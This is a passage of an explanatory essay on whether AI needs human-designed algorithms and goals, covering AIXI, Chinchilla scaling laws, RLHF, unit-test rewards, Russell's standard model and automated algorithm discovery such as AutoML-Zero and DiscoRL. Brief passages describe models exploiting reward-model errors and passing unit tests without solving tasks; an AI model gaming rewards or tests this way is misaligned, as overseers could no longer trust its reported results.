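No computer can run AIXI, because that would require working out what every program outputs, including programs that never finish. Hutter therefore defined a version, AIXI*tl*, that considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per turn. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, AIXI*tl* first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its expected reward. On each turn, it runs the programs it found proofs for and follows the one with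 the highest estimate. Hutter claims that the result is at least as good as any other agent within the same limits.

After an initial search for proofs, AIXI*tl* takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps per turn. If programs can be up to 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters, each turn takes about 10³⁰¹ times as much work as running one program. As with Levin search, a trillionfold speed-up would raise the maximum program length by about 40 bits. AIXI therefore shows that intelligence doesn't need an elaborate design, but it doesn't show that any machine could be fast enough to do without one.

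Even with unlimited compute, AIXI's behaviour depends on the language used to measure program length, because program length determines how much weight AIXI gives each program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard but notes that a bad choice of weights can stop it from ever acting optimally. For instance, the weights might strongly favour programs that predict no further reward after any departure from a fixed routine. AIXI would then keep to the routine and never find out that the prediction was false.

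AIXI is the most extreme case for computation, but its rewards also come from outside, so the claim that humans set AI's goals still holds. Hutter says that people will eventually be the agent's environment and "want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He adds that unlimited compute would make perfect chess trivial but would not solve driving, because driving well is hard even to define. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to more general measures of what is desirable, but someone still has to supply those measures.

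### Scaling laws

In practice, training adjusts parameters a little at a time instead of trying every program. Levin's guarantee doesn't apply to this method, so researchers have to measure how much extra compute helps. For language models, they have found fairly regular patterns, known as scaling laws.

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the same quantity as in the photograph example, averaged over a large amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They found that this formula described the results:

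L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word in human writing is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on limited text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to their results and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

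They used their results to plan Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

- 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 0.083
- 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.163
- L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. For ten times as many operations, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, so each grows by the square root of ten, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The second term falls to 0.056 and the third to 0.118, for a loss of 1.86. The typical probability the model gives to the right token, measured by the geometric mean, rises from 14.4% to 15.5%, compared with 18.5% for a perfect predictor.

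Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and refitted the same formula. They found that the original team had accidentally stopped the fitting procedure too early and had rounded the constants enough to distort the predictions. The corrected floor is higher, so there is less to gain from more compute.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 re-estimate |
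|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss at Chinchilla's size | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Share of the gap to the floor closed | 29% | 34% |

On either fit, ten times the compute closes about a third of the remaining gap, and a hundred times closes half or slightly more. More compute keeps helping, but each further gain is smaller and takes more of it. This is still far better than Levin search, where a hundredfold speed-up only extends the search to programs fewer than seven bits longer.

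A faster machine can perform the extra operations in the same time, but it can't supply the other three trillion tokens of text. The example also assumes that people use the compute well. Chinchilla was trained with about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less text. On a broad test of multiple-choice questions, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. The improvement came mainly from dividing the compute better between model size and text.

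The constants depend on the training method, and small changes to them matter a lot. If a better method raised b from 0.28 to 0.30 and changed nothing else in the 2022 fit, Chinchilla's predicted loss would fall by 0.07, about as much as it would with ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues urge researchers to look for methods that raise these exponents. A scaling law therefore measures what compute adds to a given design, and people may be able to find a better design.

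### How researchers see scaling in 2026

Researchers still use the Chinchilla approach widely, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes, but they are now more careful about its predictions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times the compute. The formula fitted well when the large runs were included, but when fitted only to the small runs, it predicted the large ones poorly, and the errors grew with the gap in compute. This also makes the worked example less certain, since both of its models are much larger than any that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their fit.

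Developers also no longer aim only for the lowest loss from a training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only if training is the sole cost. A company that expects many users may train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it.

Lower loss doesn't necessarily mean greater ability. Sutton told Patel that predicting what a person would say is different from predicting what will happen in the world, so on his view a model could get close to the lowest possible loss and still understand little. Patel thinks language models already have good models of the world, because they need them to predict text. The formula can't settle this, because Sutton and Patel could agree on a model's loss and still disagree about what it had learned to reach it.

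Genewein and colleagues, whose report comes mostly from Google DeepMind, consider further scaling one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They say scaling laws have predicted performance very well over limited ranges, though simple ones sometimes fail. They estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They leave open whether progress would be slow because each new ability needs many times more compute than the last, or whether abilities would grow exponentially, in proportion to effective compute. They think data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the world may make up for a shortage of text, which is close to what Sutton recommends. They also think the current approach could reach its limits by the end of the decade.

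### Running a capable mind faster

More compute can also run an existing system faster or run more copies of it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His main example is an emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular human brain. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

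This example doesn't refute the speed claim, because Bostrom starts with a mind that is already generally intelligent, as Vinge did with the fast-thinking prisoner. But Bostrom also argued that a speed superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to build a better kind of mind, a "quality superintelligence". If so, speed could produce higher intelligence indirectly, through research. This depends on whether human-level researchers could find the better design given enough time, and on how much of their work has to wait for the outside world. To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, the tenth of a second that a message takes to reach the other side of the world would feel like more than a day.

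Extra compute can also run more copies of an AI system. Genewein and colleagues calculate that ten more years of tenfold annual growth would make ten billion times as much effective compute available. For every AI system running today, there could then be more copies than there are people. Like extra processors, copies help most with work that splits into independent parts. Genewein and colleagues also consider a slower trend, in which the computing cost of a fixed task falls only fourfold a year. A job that costs a billion dollars today would still fall to just under a thousand dollars in ten years. More computation could therefore transform much intellectual work even if AI systems never became more capable.

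The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in "Fast Thinking", an essay in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, that speed is necessary for a mind but not sufficient. He was replying to John Searle, who had argued that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Dennett thought a creature has to work out what matters in its surroundings in time to act on it, so a system that always reaches the right answer too late isn't intelligent in any practical sense. Legg and Hutter's definition, by contrast, leaves speed out.

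Speed can matter a great deal even when the algorithm stays the same. The language model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and needs about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all, to produce one token. A person doing the same calculation by hand, at one operation a second, would get the same token after about 4,400 years.

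## The case that humans still design the algorithms and set the goals

### Lovelace and Turing

A fast machine still needs a procedure and a goal. Ada Lovelace argued in 1843 that people have to supply the procedure. She wrote in *Notes by the Translator* that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." She wanted to guard against exaggerated ideas of the engine, but the limit she described was narrower than people who quote her often assume. Someone had to know the series of operations, even if no one knew the answer or had ever worked out the formula by hand.

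Her longest example is a program for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions. The engine would use each number it found to calculate the next. At certain steps it would test whether a value had reached zero, and stop or continue depending on the result. She also thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes as operations. In both cases the machine works out the consequences of rules that people wrote.

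Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace a century later in the paper that proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He pointed out that she could judge only by the evidence she had. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns.

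He then answered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise anyone. He wrote that machines often surprised him, partly because people don't see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it. He had a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs from earlier ones. This refutes the variant, but Lovelace never claimed that people could foresee the engine's results, and a person still designed the program even if its output surprises them.

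In his reply about learning, Turing guessed that a program for the imitation game would need at most about a billion binary digits, which sixty programmers would have taken fifty years to write at his own rate of a thousand digits a day. He proposed instead writing a program like a child's mind and then teaching it. He didn't think computers needed to be faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

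Turing expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which makes it odd to insist that the machine does only what people know how to order. But in his scheme people still write the child program, hand out rewards and punishments, and decide which versions to keep. Turing also accepted that a learning machine's basic rules never change. Learning alters only lesser, temporary rules, much as a country passes new laws under the same constitution. In the photograph sorter described earlier, training changed 30,730 parameters but not the gradient step. So Turing answered the claim that people design the machine's finished behaviour, but not the claim that they design its learning procedure.

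### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), could point to a learning machine that had succeeded. His main evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was IBM's work on checkers. The simplest game-playing program, he explained, gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning version periodically reviews past games and looks for the weights that best separate wins from losses.

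After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat its programmer. Wiener granted that people had fixed the list of factors, but he thought the machine was no longer fully under its maker's control. He rejected the common view that a machine can produce only what people put into it.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central claims. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will, and that the "intentions" it seems to show are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who denied this had to believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

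The checkers program fits both accounts. Samuel chose the aim of winning, the factors and the rule for changing the weights, but he didn't choose the weights themselves, and he couldn't beat the resulting program. Wiener's warnings also apply to machines without a will of their own. In one, a bottle factory runs for maximum productivity, as its owner asked, and bankrupts him with stock he cannot sell. Wiener wanted people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want, because a fast machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. Samuel could accept all of this and still say, correctly, that the goal came from the owner, but supplying a goal doesn't give anyone control over how a machine pursues it.

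Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears largely unjustified, though he also faulted Wiener for having underestimated computers in 1952. Other builders of learning machines put more emphasis on what the machines could originate. Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that researchers often justified early work on machine learning by pointing to the machines' apparent capacity for originality.

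### Data, architecture and next-word prediction

Many more steps separate the makers of a current language model from its behaviour than separated Samuel from his program's behaviour. For example, a user might ask the model to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle number of the sorted list or, if the list has an even number of entries, usually the average of the middle two, so the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5.

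Long before anyone makes this request, people choose the model's architecture, its size and the text it will learn from. They decide how much of that text should be computer code and what to filter out. They also choose the first objective, which for most models is to predict the next token. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})]

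This is the photograph sorter's loss averaged over tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If it assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to three successive tokens of a median function, the losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, which average 0.34.

The loss formula measures only how well the model predicts text. If a forum post contains a median function with a bug, the loss falls when the model predicts the bug. A person set the goal of imitating text, and any skill at programming comes from regularities in what programmers wrote. People also chose to have the model predict one token after another. *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025) describes an alternative, a diffusion model for code that fills in a text over several passes and doesn't have to work from left to right.

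### Preference training

Imitation produces a model that continues text rather than one that answers requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the next steps, starting with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from sample requests and good answers. Developers then collect comparisons by showing a person two answers to the same request and having them pick the better one. For example, the person might choose between a median function with explanatory comments and one without.

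A second network, the reward model, learns to give the winners higher scores. According to *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025), the model's loss for one comparison is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are its scores for the winning and losing answers, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability. The loss is 0.31 if the winner scores one point more than the loser and 1.31 if it scores one point less. Training reduces the loss by raising the winner's score relative to the loser's.

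*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that developers need this second network because they have no access to the true human reward. They use a learned score instead. People supplied the comparisons and the fitting rule, but nobody wrote the function that scores new answers. At this stage, humans set the goals only in a looser sense, because training produced part of the objective.

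The language model then practises writing answers, and training raises the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the request, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model π has drifted from the starting model π_ref. It is the average, over answers the current model writes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula and takes the model as it stood just after instruction tuning as the starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for the penalty, which is that a model trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

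A person sets β, and the choice strongly affects the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the ideal result as the starting model tilted towards high-reward answers, with each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. Suppose the starting model writes the bare function 80% of the time and the commented one 20%, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With the same human comparisons, the commented version rises to 40% if β = 1 and to more than 99.9% if β = 0.1.

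The formula also limits how much human judgments can change the model's answers. It multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer that model would almost never write stays rare unless its reward is very high.

### Tasks that a computer can check

For code, developers can run the program and skip the reward model. In *ExecVerify* (2026), the reward is the number of unit tests a program passes divided by the total number of tests. A unit test pairs an input with the expected output. Suppose the median task comes with four:

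- 3, 1, 2 should give 2
- 5 should give 5
- 9, 7, 8, 1, 2 should give 7
- 4, 4, 4 should give 4

All four lists have an odd number of entries. The table shows the reward for three functions the model might write, first with these four tests and then with a fifth added, in which the list 1, 2, 3, 4 should give 2.5. If a function picks a single entry from a list with an even number of entries, it picks the later of the two middle ones.

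| Function | Reward, four tests | Reward, five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the middle entry without sorting | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sorts, then takes the middle entry | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sorts, and averages the two middle entries of an even list | 1 | 1 |

With four tests, training does not reward the correct function more than the second one, which is wrong on most even lists. Whoever writes the fifth test changes what the model learns without writing any of the function.

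*ExecVerify* has the model make eight attempts at each task. The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt's score with the group's average, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all eight score the same, the comparison provides no training signal. People choose the number of attempts and the length of training (500 steps). They also choose the drift penalty, which *ExecVerify* sets to zero, so nothing in its objective keeps the model close to its starting point.

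Choosing the tasks also takes work. *Dream-Coder 7B* used about 17,000 tasks, each with at least five unit tests. Its developers removed near-duplicates, had another model try every task eight times, and dropped the ones it always got right. The developers wrote the rule for what was too easy, but which tasks were removed depended on the other model's results.

Models can write the tests as well. *CVeDRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to do this, because models that had only imitated examples produced too many faulty tests. People still set the criteria for judging the model's tests, including whether a test runs and how many of a program's branches it exercises.

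Unit tests often miss unusual cases, and *TritonRL* (2025) warns that models can learn to pass them without solving the task, a form of specification gaming. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) therefore replaces the tests with a formal specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and rewards the model when a verifier can prove that the program meets it for every input. The share of programs that passed verification rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a benchmark for verified code. The model also had to fix issues in real software projects, and the share of issues it resolved, as judged by each project's hidden tests, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

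A specification can still leave something out. Someone might define the median as a number such that at least half the entries are no larger and at least half are no smaller. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, that definition allows 3 as well as 2.5. A verifier would then approve the second function in the table for every list, though the user may have wanted the average of the two middle entries. A proof covers all inputs rather than a few test cases, but somebody or something still has to decide what to prove.

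### Written rules and the user's request

AI companies also write down in ordinary language how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Such a document can cover cases that unit tests can't check, such as what to do when a request is ambiguous or when the model can't make the tests pass. The document affects a model's parameters only through training data or scores, so people or another model judge which answers fit it. The people who write the document choose its principles, but they often leave a model to interpret and apply them.

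The user supplies the last part of the goal. Someone who types "write a median function" changes no parameters, and may not have thought about lists with an even number of items. The model fills in that detail from what it learned. If it is working as an agent, which carries out a job over many steps, it may also decide to read the surrounding files, write its own tests and look up how the rest of the program handles empty lists. Samuel would call these subsidiary intentions. They follow from the user's request, but the link is much looser than the one Samuel described because it runs through billions of parameters that no programmer specified.

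People choose something at every stage, so the claim that humans set the goals is largely true of current practice. But different people set different objectives at different times, and no single human goal governs the result. For example, the people who wrote the forum posts, the labellers, the test writers, the company and the user may all want different things from a median function.

### Russell's standard model

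*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes a "standard model" of AI in which people define the objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A route planner, for example, is given a cost function to minimize, and a reinforcement learner is given a reward to maximize. Russell finds the same pattern in control theory, statistics and economics. It goes back to Aristotle's view that people deliberate about means and take the end as given.

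Russell describes this approach in order to reject it. He thinks people can seldom state an objective completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as chess, and that a more capable machine will pursue a badly stated objective more effectively. One of his examples is the software that selects social media posts. People set it to maximize clicks, and he argues that it learns to make users' clicks more predictable.

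He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain about those preferences and learn them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to ask before acting. Suppose a coding agent is 80% sure that its user wants the average for even lists. A correct guess gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20, because it would corrupt a report. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it asks first, and the user stops it whenever it is wrong, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The same reasoning gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. The argument assumes that the user knows the right answer and that asking is little trouble, and an agent that was already certain would gain nothing by asking.

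Russell's proposal changes how the machine gets its goals, but the goals still come from people. Designers also choose the principle that human preferences are what matter and decide how the machine should interpret behaviour as evidence of those preferences. Humans would therefore still set the goals, although nobody would write out the objective in full.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

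Defenders of the design claim sometimes appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. One version is about learning. Suppose a hidden rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, so there are eight possible rules. A learner sees the answers for two inputs and has to predict the third. Two rules fit what it has seen; one gives 0 for the third input and the other gives 1. If all eight rules are equally likely, every method of predicting is right half the time, and the same is true for any number of inputs. Another version is about search. Averaged over every possible objective, all search methods that never try the same candidate twice do equally well.

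The median tests have the same weakness, because infinitely many functions pass all four but behave differently on other lists. Passing is evidence of a good function only if some functions were more likely than others before the tests were run, for instance because programmers tend to write short functions that do something sensible.

The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs a bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations to others that fit the data equally well. This counts against the idea that a machine could start with no assumptions and become intelligent through speed.

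The theorem doesn't show that a person has to choose the bias. Babies learn language with whatever biases evolution gave them. A program that searches for learning rules could also find a useful bias by testing candidates on real problems, although the search would have a bias of its own. Nor does the theorem show that the bias must be narrow. It averages over all possible rules, nearly all of which have no pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand can be written as a program more than ten bits shorter than a full list of their answers. In a world with regularities, a mild preference for simple explanations, like the one in Hutter's AIXI, can help with a very wide range of problems.

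The theorem has no bearing on the goals claim, because it takes the measure of success as given.

### Who writes the behaviour

The most common reply to the case so far is that people design the training procedure but don't write the resulting behaviour. An engineer who has never heard of a median could run every stage described above and end up with a model that computes one. Nobody could work out that function from the loss formula, and usually nobody can identify the parameters that implement it.

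As with the photograph sorter, the design claim still holds for the learning procedure but not for the rule the finished model follows. The reply doesn't address the goals claim, and it does little to weaken the automation claim, whose defenders already say that the human work is in setting up the process.

A defender can answer, as Samuel did, that whatever follows from a programmer's rules belongs to the programmer. But by that standard, Euclid would deserve credit for every theorem anyone has since proved from his axioms. Turing thought people make this mistake because they imagine that all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with it. Working out those consequences takes effort, and in a trained model the machine does that work.

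People did, in a sense, write the median function, because the model learned from the many median functions that programmers have published, though the people who trained the model didn't write it. Sutton's remark that language models are a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge applies here. It is harder to say that people wrote the checkers program's behaviour, because the program found weights that its author didn't have and used them to beat him. How far people wrote a model's behaviour therefore depends on the task and on how much of the answer was already in the data.

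### Goals from evolution

Human-set goals are a weak reason to deny that a machine is really intelligent, though people who accept the goals claim often reason this way. Humans didn't choose their own basic drives, such as hunger, fear and affection for their children. Natural selection shaped those drives over millions of years by reproductive success, a standard no human picked. If a mind had to be the source of its own goals to be intelligent, people wouldn't be intelligent either.

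Turing had already drawn the parallel when he compared the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. People do set the objectives of current systems, but the parallel undermines the inference that those systems therefore aren't intelligent. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent can be intelligent even though its rewards come from outside it.

Evolution had no purpose, whereas a company that trains a model has one and can answer for the result. That matters for responsibility, but it is hard to see why a drive should count for more because nobody intended it. Russell makes a different distinction, that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not. This is a view about what machines should do, and it doesn't imply that they are unable to pursue their own objectives.

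Samuel would probably have resisted the comparison, since he thought anyone who denied his view had to treat the human will as an illusion. Many philosophers would disagree, because they hold that a person's will can be real even though it has causes. If they are right, the causes of a machine's goals don't settle whether the machine has any goals of its own.

The more serious difference is that people can question the drives they were born with. They fast, and they take vows of celibacy and use contraception even though natural selection favored reproduction. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, treat this kind of reflection as part of intelligence. They think Russell is right to give up fixed objectives but should have gone further, because what people want isn't always good. In their view, a machine that efficiently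 pursues pointless ends isn't really intelligent, however well it satisfies human preferences. To be intelligent, it would have to be able to reason about which ends are worth having.

If they are right, the comparison with evolution helps the case only for machines that can assess the goals they were given, and a median function's reward gives a model no practice at that. But their argument concerns what a machine can do with its goals, so a machine could meet their standard even if people supplied its first goals. The standard is also demanding for people. A safecracker who can open every lock in the city would fail it, though most people would still call him intelligent.

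## The case that machines can take over the design of algorithms

### Good, Schmidhuber and Clune

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument that machines will eventually replace people as the designers of machines. In a 1965 essay he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

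Good's definition implies that the machine would be a better designer than humans, but it doesn't imply an intelligence explosion, because each machine could design a better successor while the improvements kept shrinking. If the first redesign added 10 points to some measure of ability and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20 points. Good also didn't explain how to build the first machine. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call his explosion a conceptual idea without a formal or algorithmic framework.

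Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It starts with a program, a utility function to maximize, and axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and its own code. Part of the program acts in the world while another part searches for proofs. The machine switches to new code if it finds a proof that doing so would bring more expected utility than continuing to search. It can even replace the proof searcher. Unlike Turing's child machine, which had permanent rules underneath its learning, the Gödel machine can change its learning procedure. A person still writes the first program, the axioms and the utility function.

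The Gödel machine is named after Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore miss helpful changes because it cannot prove that they would help. A bigger difficulty is that people can almost never prove that a change to a realistic AI system will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code. The tool sounds useful, but if it is suited to one setup, it may confuse the program in other setups. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version was workable until capable language-model agents arrived, and the later systems described in that paper test changes instead of proving that they will help.

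Jeff Clune, one of Zhang's co-authors, had argued in 2019 that the history of machine learning points towards automated design. Learned features had already replaced hand-designed ones in vision, and Clune expected the same to happen to network structures, learning algorithms, and the tasks on which systems train. He called a system that automates all three an AI-generating algorithm. His main evidence that this could work was evolution, which produced human brains without a designer. This shows that blind search can produce general intelligence, but evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and repeating it on a computer may not be feasible.

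### The propose-and-score loop

The systems that researchers have actually built mostly follow the same loop:

1. Propose a candidate, such as a learning rule or an edit to a program.
2. Run it.
3. Score the result with the evaluator.
4. Keep the candidate if it scores well enough, and otherwise discard it.
5. Build new candidates from the ones that survived, and repeat until the time or money runs out.

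The photograph sorter's training loop was also designed to improve a score, but it adjusted only the weights. When the candidate is a learning algorithm, the system has to train at least one model with that algorithm before scoring it, so one step of the outer loop can require a whole training run.

A search for a program can take far fewer tries if it keeps partial successes. Suppose a good program needs five particular lines, and a random guess at any line is right one time in a hundred. If the search can only test whether the whole program is correct, it needs about 100⁵ tries, or ten billion. If the score rises with each correct line, the search can settle one line at a time, at about 100 tries each, or 500 in all. Levin search can't save tries this way because it only tests for finished answers. The saving depends on an evaluator that scores partial solutions, and for many problems nobody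 has one.

Early attempts lacked a good evaluator. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own rules of thumb, but according to Ren and colleagues, it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules.

### AutoML-Zero

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested how far the loop could get with very little human knowledge built in. Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict gives an answer for one example, and Learn changes the memory once the correct answer is known. The programs can use 65 operations, including addition, sines and matrix multiplication. The researchers limited the list to operations that people typically learn by high school, and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

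The search begins with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, it picks ten at random and copies the best of them. It usually changes the copy at random, such as by inserting an instruction. It then adds the copy to the population and removes the oldest program. The evaluator trains each program on small tasks and measures its accuracy. A typical task is to tell apart two kinds of CIFAR-10 picture, such as frogs and trucks, with each picture reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers.

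The largest experiments used 10,000 processes and ran for five days. At the reported rate of 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second per processor core, that allows for roughly 9 to 43 trillion programs. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer neural network on pairs of classes not used in the search. On full-size images, the best program classified 84.06% correctly, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear model. In that program, the search had rediscovered several known techniques, such as adding noise to the inputs and scaling every gradient to the same length.

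Real and colleagues also report that the search produced backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a layered network. But they gave it much more help in that experiment, allowing only the operations that two-layer networks need and fixing the length of each function to match a known solution.

Other experiments began with a working network and changed the conditions. When the programs had only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 searches added noise inside the network, which helps prevent memorizing, but none of 30 did so with 800 examples. When the programs had little time to train, all 30 searches produced a step size that shrinks during training, compared with 3 of 30 when they had more time. The search therefore adapted its algorithms to the task, which is part of what a human designer does.

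The results were still far behind human work. The three-second training method described earlier reaches 94% on all ten classes, a much harder task than telling two apart. The search space could not express convolutions. It also could not express batch normalization, a common technique that uses several examples at once, because the programs handled one example at a time. People had to tune the constants in the winning programs and work out by hand what some lines did. In 2023, a Google team that included Real and Liang ran a related search that started from AdamW, a widely used human-designed optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters during training), rather than from nothing. The search found a simpler optimizer, called Lion, that worked on large models.

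### DiscoRL

Real and colleagues tested learning algorithms on small images. Oh and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, searched for a reinforcement-learning rule that could compete with those experts had developed over decades.

DQN, a method from DeepMind that learned to play Atari games, uses a standard rule of this kind. Suppose an agent estimates its total future reward from its current position at 8. It makes a move, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a position from which it estimates a future reward of 10. With later rewards discounted by 1%, the rule sets a target of 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, and the agent moves its estimate from 8 towards 10.9. People chose the formula and decided that the estimate should represent future reward.

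DiscoRL replaces the formula with a neural network, called the meta-network. It reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent to learn towards. Some of those targets are for predictions that have no assigned meaning. The search for a good meta-network runs as follows:

1. Start with random parameters, which give a random learning rule.
2. Let a large population of agents play different games and learn from the meta-network's targets.
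3. Measure how well the agents play after these updates.
4. Calculate how a small change to each parameter of the meta-network would have changed that performance, and adjust the parameters accordingly.

Step 4 requires working backwards through the agents' own learning to calculate a meta-gradient. This gives the search a direction, so DiscoRL doesn't have to try random changes as AutoML-Zero did.

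The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on a more varied set of 103 games. They then froze the rules and used them to train new agents from scratch. Oh and colleagues report that the rules beat or matched leading human-designed methods on several benchmarks, including games not used in the search. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) gives a similar account of the published results. Performance improved as the researchers added more varied games. Some of the predictions with no assigned meaning signaled large upcoming rewards, and others tracked how uncertain the agent's later choices would be.

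This is stronger evidence against the design claim than AutoML-Zero, because the comparison is with methods that researchers use in practice. People still built the framework around the rule, deciding what inputs the meta-network could use and what form its targets took. They also supplied the games, whose rewards other people had designed.

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026), an independent researcher, tried to replace the human-made games with games generated by random neural networks. Each game has four possible actions and lasts 128 steps, and its rewards come partly from following a randomly generated strategy. Gaspard trained a new learning rule on sixteen of these games. The rule then trained new agents better than an untrained rule did on all 26 test games, including six designed by people, but it scored below DQN on all six.

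The experiment was small, so the result doesn't show that human-made games are necessary. It used about 616 hours of graphics-processor time and produced only one rule. Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores, or about 123,000 core-hours, though Gaspard warns that the two amounts aren't directly comparable. Using random games also didn't remove human design entirely, because Gaspard designed the family of games and kept only those in which a standard learner could beat simple fixed patterns of play.

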